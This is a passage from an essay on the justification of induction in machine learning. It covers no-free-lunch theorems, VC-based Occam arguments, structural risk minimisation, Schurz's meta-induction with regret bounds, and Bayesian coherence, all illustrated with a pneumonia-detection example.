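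For 20 candidates and 10,000 images, the margin is 1.7 points. If the best candidate has an expected true risk of 5% and the worst 40%, A's expected true risk is at most 6.7% and B's is at least 38.3%. B can do better than A on average only if the best and worst candidates are within about 3.5 points of each other, in which case the choice hardly matters. Full cross-validation has a similar guarantee with a different constant, provided the number of parts stays fixed as the data grow. The result also covers candidates that don't take a hypothesis class as an input, so the engineers could use it to choose the number of neighbours for a nearest-neighbour classifier.

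This doesn't contradict Wolpert's theorem, in which A and B both have an expected error of one half on unseen cases. Wolpert attributed the compatibility to the difference between errors on unseen cases and errors on all cases. That difference matters when there are eight kinds of oatmeal, but it is often negligible in practice. If cases consist of 40 yes-or-no features and are spread evenly over all the combinations, the two kinds of expected error differ by less than one in a million for samples of up to a million. Sterkenburg and Grünwald offer a better explanation. If all labelings are equally likely, every candidate, including the best, is almost certain to have an error close to one half. A still picks a nearly best candidate and B a nearly worst one, but the two candidates have nearly the same error.

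Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that ERM and cross-validation have a bias of their own, since these methods assume that the evidence so far is not misleading. But they argue that the i.i.d. assumption is already part of the problem these methods are meant to solve, and that under it the bias is provably good. Their case against B therefore does depend on an assumption about the world. The i.i.d. assumption is much weaker than an assumption about which patterns are common, since it holds even in the random universe where nothing can be learned.

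### Who justifies the class?

Hume thought every induction depends on one principle, the uniformity of nature. Sterkenburg and Grünwald draw on philosophers who think this was a mistake. Elliott Sober argued in 1988 that Hume confused two claims that differ in the order of their quantifiers. Every inductive inference needs some assumption about the world, but it doesn't follow that they all need the same one, just as every patient may have a doctor without one doctor treating everybody. The engineers assume that a line can roughly separate healthy lungs from sick ones on their graph, while a bank that scores loan applications assumes something quite different.

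Samir Okasha similarly argues that Hume's argument presupposes a universal rule for going from data to beliefs, and fails without one. He still accepts Bayesian updating, because its result depends on a person's prior beliefs as well as on the data. John Norton's material theory of induction is more radical. Norton holds that facts about the subject at hand are what support an inductive inference, and he rejects every general formal scheme, including the Bayesian one. Sterkenburg and Grünwald can't reject all such schemes, since machine learning consists of general formal procedures. They conclude that a general procedure can be respectable if it takes the local assumption as an input.

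One objection is that somebody must still justify the local assumption. If the engineers say that lines have worked for similar diseases, they are making another induction, whose assumptions need justifying in turn, and so on. Sober acknowledged this. Okasha finds such a regress less troubling than having all of science depend on one enormous untestable assumption, but Sterkenburg and Grünwald don't think that settles the matter. They observe that the regress soon moves outside machine learning, because the engineers' beliefs about pneumonia came from medicine and not from a learning algorithm. The remaining problem is Hume's original one, which the no-free-lunch theorems have made no worse.

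In a 2025 paper, Sterkenburg goes further and questions the demand for foundations. Charles Sanders Peirce, Isaac Levi and Bas van Fraassen all held, in different ways, that inquiry starts from beliefs that nobody at the time has real cause to doubt, and that the useful question is how to improve them. Model-relative guarantees suit this view because they show how best to proceed from given assumptions. They fit the practice of machine learning less well because, as Sterkenburg concedes, engineers often settle on a neural network by trial and error, without well-formulated beliefs for it to represent.

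The training error gives evidence about the class, which weakens the regress objection. The engineers don't have to know beforehand that a linear model can detect pneumonia well. If the class has low capacity, a low training error is evidence that it contains a good function, and a high one is evidence that it doesn't. But this evidence depends on the i.i.d. assumption, which a low training error doesn't support, so a sceptic should ask for a justification of that assumption. It clearly fails when the model is used at a second hospital with different scanners and patients, and there the regress objection applies fully.

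### Simplicity as a means to an end

Occam's razor is the principle that, other things being equal, we should prefer the simpler hypothesis. Sterkenburg's 2025 paper derives a version of it from the fundamental theorem. The argument is that ERM has its guarantees only if the class has finite VC dimension, and the guarantees get stronger as the dimension falls. We should want the guarantees, so we should keep the class as simple as our knowledge of the problem allows. Sterkenburg takes this means-ends form of argument from formal learning theory, where philosophers such as Kevin Kelly ask what a learner must assume to reach a given kind of success. Others have defended the razor by claiming that the world is simple, which is hard to establish, or that simple theories are convenient, which is no reason to expect accurate predictions.

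Simplicity here means low capacity, which is a property of classes and not of single functions. A list of 1,000 rules needs 2,120 images whether the rules are short or very complicated. Judea Pearl noted in 1978 that such results depend on the number of hypotheses and that the hypotheses' individual simplicity is incidental. Sterkenburg regards this as a strength, because a class's VC dimension stays the same however we describe its functions, whereas the length of a single function's description depends on the language we use. The class of sine curves with one parameter counts as complex on this measure because it can fit almost any data. Critics have replied that it ought to count as simple, but capacity is an equally natural measure of complexity.

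The means-ends argument also withstands an objection from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos. In 1999 he argued from the no-free-lunch theorems that for every domain where the simpler of two equally well-fitting functions predicts better, there is another where it predicts worse. Sterkenburg agrees, but the argument implies only that a simple class makes it easier to find its best member and to tell how good that member is, not that simple functions predict better.

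Taken to the extreme, the advice would be to use a class with a single function in it, which leaves nothing to learn. To see what holds it in check, split the true risk of the returned function ĥ into two parts:

L(ĥ) = min L(h) + [L(ĥ) − min L(h)],

where both minimums are over the class. The first part, the approximation error, is the true risk of the best function in the class. The part in brackets, the estimation error, is how far the algorithm fell short of it. A simpler class gives a better guarantee on the estimation error, but it may have a larger approximation error because it leaves out good functions. The theory covers only the estimation error. The engineers have to use what they know about pneumonia to judge how simple a class they can afford, and they often know too little to justify a small one.

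### Structural risk minimisation

Sterkenburg's 2026 paper extends the argument to people in that position. They can list several classes in advance, from simple to complex, and let the data help to choose between them. Each class gets a positive weight, and the weights add up to at most 1. If class i has weight wᵢ, it receives a share wᵢδ of the tolerated failure probability, which determines a margin εᵢ for that class. By the union bound, the training errors of all functions in all the classes are then accurate to within their margins, with probability at least 1 − δ. Structural risk minimisation, or SRM, returns the function with the lowest sum of training error and margin. Up to a constant factor, the margin for a class of VC dimension dᵢ is

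√[ (dᵢ + ln(1/wᵢ) + ln(1/δ)) / n ].

The margin penalises complex classes, so SRM is a form of regularisation, which gives up some fit to the training data for simplicity.

Suppose the engineers have 2,120 images and two classes of rules, one with 1,000 rules and the other with a billion. Weighting the classes equally gives each a failure probability of 2.5%. The earlier formula for finite classes then gives margins of 5.2 points for the small class and 7.7 for the large one. SRM will choose a rule from the large class only if its training error is at least 2.5 points lower than that of every rule in the small class.

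Sterkenburg's second means-ends argument is that anyone who wants these guarantees for a very rich class must trade fit for simplicity in this way. The mathematical support is weaker than for the first argument, since nobody has proved that every method with such guarantees makes this trade. But Sterkenburg does prove that ERM cannot replace SRM when the combined class has infinite VC dimension. For any reference function in the class and each large enough sample size n, Sterkenburg constructs a source with 2n equally likely cases, whose labels agree with the reference function only two thirds of the time. ERM fits the wrong labels along with the right ones, and with probability above 1/45, its true risk exceeds the reference function's by at least 1/48. More data would fix this for any one such source, but no sample size is enough for all sources, because for every larger sample there is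 a source with more cases on which ERM can do just as badly.

### Choosing the classes after seeing the data

It seems the engineers could cheat. After collecting their 10,000 images, they could take the program that stored them all, declare it a class of its own, and put it first in the sequence. SRM would select the program because it has zero training error and its one-member class carries only a tiny penalty. Hoeffding's inequality for a single rule would appear to show that its true risk is below 1.4%, even though it misses every new patient with pneumonia. Malcolm Forster and Sober raised a version of this difficulty in 1994 for other methods of choosing between statistical models.

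Sterkenburg replies that the guarantees apply only to classes chosen before sampling. If the engineers had named this program in advance, with its 10,000 stored images, almost all the images they then drew would have been different. The program would have answered "no pneumonia" to those, and the engineers would have seen its failure in the training error. To be sure of having a program that had stored the right images, they would have needed a class containing such a program for every possible sample, and that class would have enormous capacity.

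The reply is correct, but it also constrains honest engineers. If they try straight lines, find a high training error and switch to curves that seem to suit the same images, the guarantee for the curves no longer holds, because the data influenced the choice. They must either collect fresh images or have listed both classes beforehand. Even then, the theory doesn't determine how to divide a rich class into simpler ones. Any division fixed in advance comes with its own guarantees, not just seemingly natural ones such as ordering polynomials by degree.

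### Whether the argument assumes a simple world

Norton suspects that appeals to simplicity always stand in for facts about the subject. On this view, preferring simple classes works when the truth happens to lie in one, and we can justify the preference only by assuming that it does. Bargagli Stoffi and colleagues formalize this suspicion. They compare two families of functions for predicting a numerical quantity, one simple and one complex, neither of which contains the other. In a "simple world" a function from the simple family generates the data, with a little noise, and in a "complex world" a function from the complex family does. They ask how many training examples are enough to ensure that the learner picks a function from the correct family.

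With enough examples, ERM and SRM both find the correct family with a probability as close to 1 as one likes. SRM's penalty reduces the number of examples needed in the simple world and increases it in the complex one, where SRM tends to choose from the wrong family when examples are few. Sterkenburg cautions that these numbers are upper bounds, which don't establish that SRM actually learns more slowly in the complex world, but accepts the general lesson that the guarantees are better in some worlds than in others.

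Sterkenburg answers that SRM is a good bet even for someone with no opinion about which world they are in, because they can gain a lot from it and lose only a little. The table illustrates this for the example with 2,120 images. It gives the near-best guarantee, which is twice the margin, for each class that could contain the best rule.

| Method | Best rule is among the 1,000 | Best rule is among the billion |
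|---|---|---|
| SRM | within 10.3 points | within 15.4 points |
| ERM on both classes together | within 15.2 points | within 15.2 points |

SRM improves the guarantee by almost 5 points if the best rule is in the small class and worsens it by 0.2 points otherwise. The contrast persists when Sterkenburg considers 100 nested classes with VC dimensions from 1 to 100. SRM's guarantee is about half as wide as that of ERM on the largest class if the best function is in the 25th class, and about 2% wider if it is only in the 100th.

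This is little help to engineers in a complex world, who might have turned to SRM precisely because a guarantee of 15 points was useless to them. Here Sterkenburg again appeals to the training error. If SRM returns a function from an early class, the margin is narrow, so the engineers can tell whether the function is any good. If it returns one from a late class, they know that the simple classes did not fit and that the margin is wide. Either way, they have some idea of whether to use the function or start again.

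The bet answers Norton's suspicion, because its small downside and possible gain don't depend on believing that the world is simple. Bargagli Stoffi and colleagues measure success differently, so the bet doesn't refute them. A scientist who wants to know which family generated the data fails by choosing the wrong one, even if its predictions are nearly as good, though the same choice may not matter much to a hospital that wants few errors. The argument also doesn't determine which simple class should come first. The early places should go to small classes, because a large class can't have a narrow margin even with nearly all the weight, but there are countless small classes and most contain nothing that can detect pneumonia.

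## Justification by optimality among rival predictors

The guarantees for ERM and SRM need the i.i.d. assumption, which fails when, for example, a hospital replaces its scanners. An older argument assumes nothing about how future cases relate to past ones. In the 1930s the philosopher Hans Reichenbach accepted Hume's conclusion that nobody can prove induction will succeed, and tried to prove instead that it will succeed if any method does.

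### Reichenbach's vindication

Reichenbach's inductive method was the straight rule, which estimates that something's long-run frequency equals its frequency so far. If 340 of the first 1,000 X-rays show pneumonia, the estimate is 34%. Sterkenburg reconstructs Reichenbach's argument for the rule in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*. If the frequency approaches a limit as cases accumulate, the straight rule will converge on it, and if there is no limit, no method can find one. So the straight rule succeeds if any method does.

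One weakness is that countless other rules pass the same test. For example, a rule that adds 1/n to the straight rule's estimate after n cases converges on the same limit. In 1936, a critic named Herz raised the worse problem that we can sometimes predict a sequence perfectly even though its frequencies have no limit. For instance, one sick patient might be followed by two healthy ones, then four sick, eight healthy, and so on. The share of sick patients would swing between about one third and two thirds forever, but anyone who spotted the pattern could predict every case, and a clairvoyant could do so even if there were no pattern.

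Reichenbach replied in 1938 that someone using the straight rule would notice the clairvoyant's record of success and infer that it will continue. He never made this precise, and it is hard to see how he could have, because the same rule would have to work on events and on other methods at once. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz separates induction about events (object-induction) from induction about methods (meta-induction). Meta-induction bases its predictions on how well the competing methods have done so far. In *Hume's Problem Solved* (2019), which builds on papers from 2008 onwards, Schurz concedes that no non-circular argument can show induction to be reliable but claims to show that meta-induction is optimal.

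### The prediction game

Schurz's mathematics comes from a branch of machine learning called prediction with expert advice, which dates from around 1990. Suppose the second hospital is trying out ten pneumonia programs. Each patient is one round. Every program outputs a probability that the patient has pneumonia, and the hospital combines the ten figures into its own prediction. A later test shows whether the patient had pneumonia, recorded as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The loss is the distance between a prediction and this result, so a program that output 0.9 for a sick patient has a loss of 0.1.

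Let L_n(F) be the hospital's total loss after n rounds and L_n(i) the total loss of program i. The hospital's regret relative to program i is

R_n(i) = L_n(F) − L_n(i).

The aim is to keep this small for every program, on every possible sequence of patients.

Copying whichever program has the lowest total loss so far works well if the leader rarely changes, but it can fail badly. Suppose there are only two rivals, one that always answers "pneumonia" and one that always answers "healthy", and every patient is the opposite of what the hospital predicted. After 1,000 patients the hospital has been wrong 1,000 times. Exactly one rival was right about each patient, so the better of them was right at least 500 times, and the hospital's regret is at least 500. A sequence like this exists for every deterministic rule that has to answer yes or no.

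A hospital can avoid this problem by stating probabilities. If it says 0.5, it loses only 0.5 whatever the truth is. It should hedge this way when the rivals' records are similar, and commit to one rival's predictions once its record is better.

### The exponentially weighted forecaster

The standard method gives each of the K rivals an initial weight of 1. In every round it predicts the weighted average of the rivals' predictions. When the outcome arrives, it multiplies each rival's weight by e^(−η × loss), using that rival's loss in the round. The learning rate η controls how sharply the weights respond to losses. After n rounds, rival i has weight e^(−ηL_n(i)).

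For ten rivals and 1,000 rounds, a good choice of η is 0.136. If one program predicts 0.9 for a sick patient and another predicts 0.2, their weights are multiplied by 0.987 and 0.897. A single round changes little, but the differences accumulate, and a program whose total loss is 20 lower than another's has 15 times the weight.

If every loss lies between 0 and 1, and η = √(8 ln K / n), then on every sequence

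L_n(F) − min L_n(i) ≤ √(n ln K / 2),

where the minimum is over the rivals. For ten rivals and 1,000 rounds the right-hand side is √(500 × 2.303), or about 34, which is 0.034 per round. If the best program has a total loss of 50, the hospital's is at most 84.

The proof tracks the total weight W_n, which starts at K. After n rounds it is at least as large as the best rival's weight, so

ln W_n ≥ −η min L_n(i).

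Now consider one round. Let pᵢ be rival i's share of the total weight and ℓᵢ its loss. The total weight shrinks by a factor equal to the sum of pᵢe^(−ηℓᵢ). A lemma behind Hoeffding's inequality states that, for losses between 0 and 1,

ln Σ pᵢe^(−ηℓᵢ) ≤ −η Σ pᵢℓᵢ + η²/8.

The sum Σ pᵢℓᵢ is the rivals' weighted average loss. The forecaster's own loss is no larger, because the loss function is convex, which means that an average of several predictions never loses more than those predictions lose on average. Adding up all the rounds gives

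ln W_n ≤ ln K − ηL_n(F) + nη²/8.

Combining this with the lower bound on ln W_n and dividing by η, we get

L_n(F) − min L_n(i) ≤ (ln K)/η + nη/8.

The first term is large if the forecaster learns too slowly, and the second is large if it overreacts. The chosen η makes the two terms equal, at about 17 each in the example. The forecaster can have a large loss only if the total weight becomes very small, which happens only if every rival has a large loss too.

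This choice of η requires knowing the number of rounds in advance. If the number is unknown, the forecaster can lower η over time, which raises the bound from 34 to about 68. Schurz's 2008 version weights each rival in proportion to the forecaster's regret relative to it, and gives no weight to rivals that have done no better than the forecaster. Its bound is √(Kn), or 100 in the example. With 1,000 rivals the bound would be 1,000, which guarantees nothing, while exponential weights would still guarantee a regret of at most 59. Schurz's later work uses exponential weights. Sterkenburg notes that no method can improve on the form √(n ln K) for bounded convex losses in general.

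A hospital that must answer yes or no could choose its answer randomly, saying "pneumonia" with the probability the forecaster gives it. The bound then applies to the hospital's expected number of errors, but only if the patients' conditions do not depend on its random choices. Schurz thinks this is too much to assume in an answer to Hume. He instead proposes a group of meta-inductivists whose yes-or-no answers together approximate the forecaster's probability.

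### A shorter proof for logarithmic loss

Under logarithmic loss, a predictor that gave probability p to what happened has a loss of −ln p, which is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. This loss has no upper limit, so the previous bound does not apply, but a stronger one does. Sterkenburg (2026) proves it in a few lines in *Solomonoff Induction*.

Let x be any sequence of outcomes and Pᵢ(x) the probability that rival i gave to the whole of it, which is the product of the probabilities it gave round by round. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so rival i's total loss is −ln Pᵢ(x). Give the rivals starting weights wᵢ that add up to 1, and let the mixture assign x the probability

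M(x) = Σ wⱼPⱼ(x).

None of the terms in this sum is negative, so M(x) ≥ wᵢPᵢ(x) for every i. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

−ln M(x) ≤ −ln Pᵢ(x) − ln wᵢ.

The left-hand side is the mixture's total loss, so its regret relative to rival i is at most −ln wᵢ. With ten equally weighted rivals, this bound is ln 10, or about 2.3, whether there are 1,000 patients or a million.

In each round, the mixture updates its weights by Bayes' rule, which for this loss is the same as exponential weighting with η = 1. The starting weights matter little if the pool is small. If the hospital gave half the weight to one favourite and split the rest equally among the others, the mixture's regret would be at most 0.7 relative to the favourite and 2.9 relative to each of the others. Sterkenburg recommends equal weights because they give the strongest guarantee that holds equally for every rival.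 The proof also works for an infinite list of rivals with unequal weights, and Ray Solomonoff's theory applies it to all computable predictors.

### What the guarantee does and doesn't require

Neither proof assumes that the patients are drawn i.i.d. from some distribution, or even that they come from a random process. The regret would still be at most 34 if a new virus arrived halfway through, or if an enemy chose each patient after inspecting the weights. ERM has no comparable guarantee for the second hospital.

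But the guarantee is only relative to the rival programs. If the new virus makes all ten lose 0.6 per patient, the hospital may lose up to 0.634, whereas predicting 0.5 every time would have lost only 0.5. Schurz accepts this and recommends using meta-induction on top of whatever methods one has, while continuing to look for better ones. Including a rival that always predicts 0.5 would cap the loss at roughly 0.5 per patient.

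The hospital also has to learn the truth about every patient. In practice, a patient who seems healthy may go home without further tests, and nobody finds out whether the programs were right. Some versions of the method work when the forecaster sees only the results of its own choices, but they must sometimes experiment, and their regret is larger. If the hospital stopped updating the weights after 1,000 patients, the theorem would give it no assurance about later ones. Because the theorem covers a procedure that keeps learning, it doesn't apply to a trained model that someone installs and leaves alone.

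Wolpert similarly thinks the guarantees provide little support for what scientists do, because scientists don't revise their theories after each new observation and compare only a few theories at a time. The guarantees are also weaker when the record is short. With ten rivals and 100 rounds, the bound is 0.107 per round, which could still leave a large difference between a good program and a mediocre one.

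### Which rivals count

How interesting an optimality claim is depends on which rivals it covers. Schurz restricts the rivals to accessible methods, those whose predictions and past results the forecaster can see. This answers the objection about the clairvoyant. Meta-induction will come to follow clairvoyants who make their predictions public and succeed, and nobody could have followed those who keep their predictions to themselves. Ebtekar and colleagues apply a similar restriction to machine learning. A program with next year's sports results written into its code would beat any predictor without that information, but losing to it is no reason to criticise a predictor, since nobody can write such a program now.

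Eckhart Arnold objected in 2010 that optimal strategies do not generally exist for infinite pools. A finite pool avoids this problem, but new programs keep appearing. *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction: The Pool of Strategies* (Sterkenburg, 2019) argues that Schurz therefore needs a form of optimality that allows for a growing pool.

Schurz's reply, *Metainduction over Unboundedly Many Prediction Methods* (2022), extends the theorem to pools that grow more slowly than exponentially. The bound for a fixed pool suggests why exponential growth is the limit. With K methods and n rounds, regret per round depends on (ln K)/n, which shrinks towards zero if K grows like n² but stays at about 0.69 if K doubles every round. This seems a sufficient answer in practice, because people could hardly keep track of a pool that grew that fast.

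### Wolpert's objection

According to the no-free-lunch theorems, all forecasters do equally well on average over all possible sequences. This is compatible with the regret bounds, as we can see from the two rivals that each give every patient the same diagnosis. Every forecaster's average total loss over all sequences of 1,000 patients is 500. On any particular sequence, the exponentially weighted forecaster's loss exceeds that of "always pneumonia" by at most 19. But if all 1,000 patients are healthy, "always pneumonia" loses 1,000 and the forecaster at most 19. The averages are equal because the forecaster does much better than "always pneumonia" on few sequences and slightly worse on many.

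Wolpert calls this a head-to-head difference and agrees that it is real, but he denies that it solves Hume's problem. In standard Bayesian decision theory, people choose the option with the lowest expected loss, regardless of how its losses compare with a rival's on each sequence. He adds that under some priors, picking the candidate with the worst record beats a coin toss, while picking the one with the best record does worse than a coin toss. In that sense, he says, meta-induction can fail when another method succeeds.

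Schurz answers that in Wolpert's comparison, the meta-inductivist cannot see the contrary method's predictions. If they were visible, meta-induction would include the contrary method among its candidates and follow it in any world where it kept outperforming the others. The example therefore doesn't refute Schurz's claim, which was only that meta-induction is optimal among accessible methods.

The point about expected loss is harder to answer. Schurz objects that the average treats all sequences as equally probable. For infinite sequences, this assigns a total probability of zero to the worlds where meta-induction does better in the long run than the methods it dominates, even though there are uncountably many such worlds and intelligent prediction has a chance of success only in them. Wolpert replies that the average is only a device for calculation, but then it gives nobody a reason to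 be indifferent between forecasters. Even someone who believed all sequences were equally probable would expect to lose 500 whatever they did, and so would have no reason to avoid meta-induction. Someone with no prior can't calculate an expected loss, and it is sensible for them to want a cap on regret, though mathematics can't prove that they should.

Part of the exchange rests on a misunderstanding. Wolpert thinks Schurz recommends a prior that treats all frequencies as equally probable, and objects that statistical physics successfully uses a prior that treats all patterns as equally probable. Schurz denies ever recommending the first prior and points out that the optimality theorem doesn't depend on any prior.

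### From meta-induction to ordinary induction

The argument up to this point supports whichever method has predicted best, even if that method is astrology. To justify ordinary induction, Schurz adds the empirical premise that inductive methods have so far predicted better than non-inductive ones. Meta-induction therefore currently favours inductive methods, and since we are justified in following meta-induction, we are justified in favouring them too.

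This resembles the circular argument that induction will work because it has worked. Wesley Salmon showed in 1957 that this argument is flawed because someone who always expects patterns to break can use the same reasoning to conclude that their method will succeed next time because it has failed until now. Schurz's argument avoids the circle because he justifies relying on track records with the optimality theorem, which doesn't presuppose induction.

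Sterkenburg thinks the argument may come as close to justifying induction as any can, but he finds that it needs a stronger premise than Schurz supplies. Science must have not only the best record, but one so much better than its competitors' that it gets nearly all the weight. If science has 100 times the weight of each of 1,000 competitors, it still has only 9% of the total, and the competitors determine the prediction if they agree with one another. Sterkenburg takes "science" to mean the scientific method as a whole, in competition with such things as horoscopes, so that Schurz doesn't first have to define induction.

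Goodman's problem also arises here. A method that agrees with science until today and contradicts it from tomorrow has the same record as science, so it gets the same weight if it is in the pool. Schurz replies that he is comparing methods people have actually used, and nobody has used this one. He also proves that a forecaster that tracks only ordinary methods can remain optimal relative to methods that switch between them, provided the number of switches grows more slowly than the number of rounds. This proof allows us to leave the strange methods out but doesn't require it, since a forecaster that gave them equal weight would also have a regret bound and might make a different prediction tomorrow.

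A regret bound, however, constrains a long series of predictions much more than any one of them. Suppose the hospital follows the exponentially weighted forecaster for 1,000 patients, except that it reverses the prediction for one of them. This adds at most 1 to its total loss, so its regret is still at most 35. Sterkenburg notes that if optimality concerned only the long run, it would permit any predictions for any finite time, and he relies on the short-run bounds to rule this out. These bounds rule out long runs of bad predictions but allow a single reversal. In *Crossing Levels*, Henderson (2023) finds no convincing argument that the justification carries over from meta-induction to object-induction. Bakshi (2025) also criticizes this step, which earlier critics had mostly left alone, in *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction*.

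Sterkenburg argues that even if the justification carries over, it supports following science's current predictions, not following science forever. Science's past success doesn't guarantee that it will stay ahead, and if it fell behind, a meta-inductivist would stop following it. In *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations*, Schurz (2024) responds with a meta-inductive method intended to justify general conclusions as well as near-term predictions. Sterkenburg accepts that a large lead can extend the justification some way ahead. If one of the hospital's programs has a total loss 50 lower than any other's, no rival can catch up in fewer than 50 patients. The hospital therefore has some reason to give that program most of the weight for the next few patients, but not to buy it and stop checking the others.

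## Bayesian coherence and the choice of prior

A mixture of rival programs updates its weights by Bayes' rule, and its regret bound holds whatever the weights mean. Bayesians take the weights to be someone's degrees of belief, and they justify the same calculation by arguing that a person's beliefs before seeing the data leave only one consistent way to learn from it. Sterkenburg traces the usual version of this view to Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage. It requires degrees of belief to follow the rules of probability and to be updated by Bayes' rule, but it leaves the choice of prior entirely open.

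### Ten X-rays

Suppose a manager at the second hospital thinks the pneumonia program's error rate there is either 5% or 20%, and gives each possibility a probability of one half. The manager tries the program on ten of the hospital's own X-rays, and it gets two wrong. If the error rate is 20%, the probability of getting exactly this sequence of right and wrong answers is 0.2² × 0.8⁸, or about 0.0067. If it is 5%, the probability is 0.05² × 0.95⁸, or about 0.0017. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the corresponding figure and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

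P(20% | data) = (0.5 × 0.0067) / (0.5 × 0.0067 + 0.5 × 0.0017) ≈ 0.80.

The manager's probability that the program would misread the next X-ray was 12.5% before the trial. It is now 17% (0.80 × 20% + 0.20 × 5%).

The calculation would have come out the same if the two errors had occurred anywhere else among the ten. Beliefs about a sequence are called exchangeable if they ignore order in this way. De Finetti proved that anyone with exchangeable beliefs about an endless sequence must reason much as the manager does. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, states the theorem as follows: some hidden quantity makes the cases independent of one another, and the person's beliefs are a weighted mixture of i.i.d. distributions. For right and wrong answers the hidden quantity is an error rate θ, and the probability of any particular sequence with k errors in n cases is

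∫ θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dπ(θ),

where π is the person's prior over error rates.

The theorem gives Bayesians a substitute for the i.i.d. assumption. ERM requires the data to be i.i.d., whereas the manager only has to believe that their order is irrelevant. A manager who expected the hospital to replace its scanners next month wouldn't believe that. Exchangeability also doesn't guarantee learning. Someone who puts all their prior probability on an error rate of one half has exchangeable beliefs, but no data will change them, as with the equal weights in the no-free-lunch theorems.

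### Betting arguments

The best-known argument for coherence concerns bets. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, someone believes a claim to degree 0.51 and its denial to degree 0.51. This person would pay 51 cents for each of two bets, one that returns $1 if the claim is true and one that returns $1 if it is false. Together the bets cost $1.02 and always return $1. Bookmakers call such a combination a Dutch book, and people whose degrees of belief obey the rules of probability are safe from it.

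A similar argument for Bayes' rule uses bets made at different times. The following hospital example uses amounts from Talbott (2001). The manager thinks there is a 0.2 probability that the program will flag the next patient, and a 0.5 probability that the patient has pneumonia if flagged. Bayes' rule requires the manager to assign pneumonia a probability of 0.5 after seeing a flag, but the manager plans to assign it 0.6. A bookmaker sells the manager a bet for 2 cents that pays 10 cents if the program flags the patient. The bookmaker also pays the manager 50 cents for a promise to pay $1 if the patient is flagged and has pneumonia. The manager returns the 50 cents if there is no flag.

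If there is no flag, the manager has lost 2 cents. If there is a flag, the bookmaker sells the manager a $1 bet on pneumonia for 60 cents, a price the manager now thinks fair. The two bets on pneumonia cancel out and leave the manager 10 cents down. The manager won 8 cents on the first bet, so the overall loss is again 2 cents.

This second argument is weaker than the first. In *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, Mahtani (2015) defends the betting arguments for the rules of probability but leaves open whether there is one for updating. The bookmaker has to know beforehand that the manager will move to 0.6, and so can't exploit a manager whose changes of mind are unpredictable. *What is conditionalization and why should we do it?* (2019) distinguishes rules about how people actually update, plan to update and are disposed to update. The betting argument seems to apply most directly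 to the rules about plans.

The argument also assumes that the manager can list in advance everything the data might reveal. If engineers study the misread X-rays and think of an explanation they had never considered, they have no earlier plan to follow. Bayesians disagree about how central the rule is. Sterkenburg notes that Simon Huttegger treats it as a core principle but Colin Howson does not.

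### Subjective and pragmatic priors

Sterkenburg and Grünwald distinguish two ways of understanding a prior. On the subjective reading, the prior records what the learner really believes, and Bayesian learning is then optimal according to those beliefs. Suppose the manager's updated beliefs give a patient a 70% probability of pneumonia. The answer "pneumonia" then has a 30% probability of being wrong, compared with 70% for "healthy". Choosing the more probable label for every patient therefore gives the lowest error rate the manager can expect, although a hospital that considers missed cases worse than false alarms would want a different cut-off. The manager can't consistently expect another algorithm to make fewer errors. Strict subjectivists don't need this optimality result, because for them coherence is the whole justification.

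The same proof works for every prior, so it gives other people only limited reason to trust the classifier. Even a manager with an absurd prior, such as certainty that pneumonia is visible only on Tuesdays, would have a classifier that was optimal under that prior.

According to Sterkenburg and Grünwald, most practitioners prefer the pragmatic reading. They assume that one of their hypotheses is true, but they choose the prior partly for convenience or to protect themselves in the worst case. For example, the engineers might use logistic regression, which calculates the probability of pneumonia from the brightness x₁ and the patch size x₂ as

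1 / (1 + e^−(a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂)).

A standard prior for b₁ and b₂ is a bell curve centred on zero. Hardly anyone thinks that nature drew these coefficients from a bell curve. But the prior has a useful effect, because the most probable coefficients after seeing the data are the ones that minimise

total logarithmic loss + (b₁² + b₂²) / 2σ²,

where σ is the width of the bell curve. The second term penalises extreme coefficients, so the prior is a form of regularisation.

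Engineers who don't believe their prior can't claim to be doing the best they can given their own beliefs, but they can appeal to theorems instead. Under weak conditions on the hypotheses, there are priors for which the learner's beliefs concentrate, at a known rate, around whichever hypothesis is true. The learner's expected error then approaches that of someone who knew the truth from the start. Like the justification for ERM, this one is model-relative, but it requires one of the hypotheses to be true, whereas ERM's guarantee holds even if every function in the class is poor.

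### When every hypothesis is false

Suppose the program's real error rate at the second hospital is 10%, which the manager ruled out by considering only 5% and 20%. According to *The Bayesian Way* (2025), as data accumulate, the posterior (the updated probabilities) concentrates on the hypothesis closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence, provided that a single hypothesis is closest and that every hypothesis had a positive prior. This divergence is the average extra logarithmic loss per case from using a hypothesis instead of the truth. Here it is 0.021 for the 5% hypothesis and 0.037 for the 20% hypothesis. After 1,000 X-rays with 100 errors, a manager who followed Bayes' rule throughout would think 5% about nine million times as probable as 20%, and so would be nearly certain of an error rate that is half the real one.

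The closest hypothesis may also be the less useful one. Suppose a program is right for 90% of patients, but the manager considers only two hypotheses: that it is right 99.99% of the time, and that it is no better than a coin toss. Under the first hypothesis, each error has a 1 in 10,000 chance. If the manager initially thought the two equally probable, ten errors in 100 patients would make the coin-toss hypothesis about eight billion times as probable as the other, and the manager would abandon a useful program. ERM would choose the program over coin tosses. Sterkenburg and Grünwald explain the difference by saying that ERM treats its hypotheses as useful rather than true. They also report worse failures in regression and classification, where the posterior never concentrates around the best predictor, no matter how much data arrives.

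There is a way to make sense of Bayes' rule without assuming that any hypothesis is true. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026) presents a result from 2016 by Pier Bissiri and colleagues, in which the posterior is the distribution q over hypotheses that minimises

(total logarithmic loss, averaged over q) + (divergence of q from the prior).

The first term rewards fit to the data, and the second penalises moving far from the prior. Anyone who accepts this as the right way to score possible beliefs has a reason to adopt the posterior, even if they know all the hypotheses are false. But a hospital that counts misread X-rays may not want to measure fit by logarithmic loss, and the betting arguments provide no reason to give the two terms equal weight. PAC-Bayes bounds, which apply to some neural networks, involve a similar trade-off.

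### Could the Bayesian view cover the other justifications?

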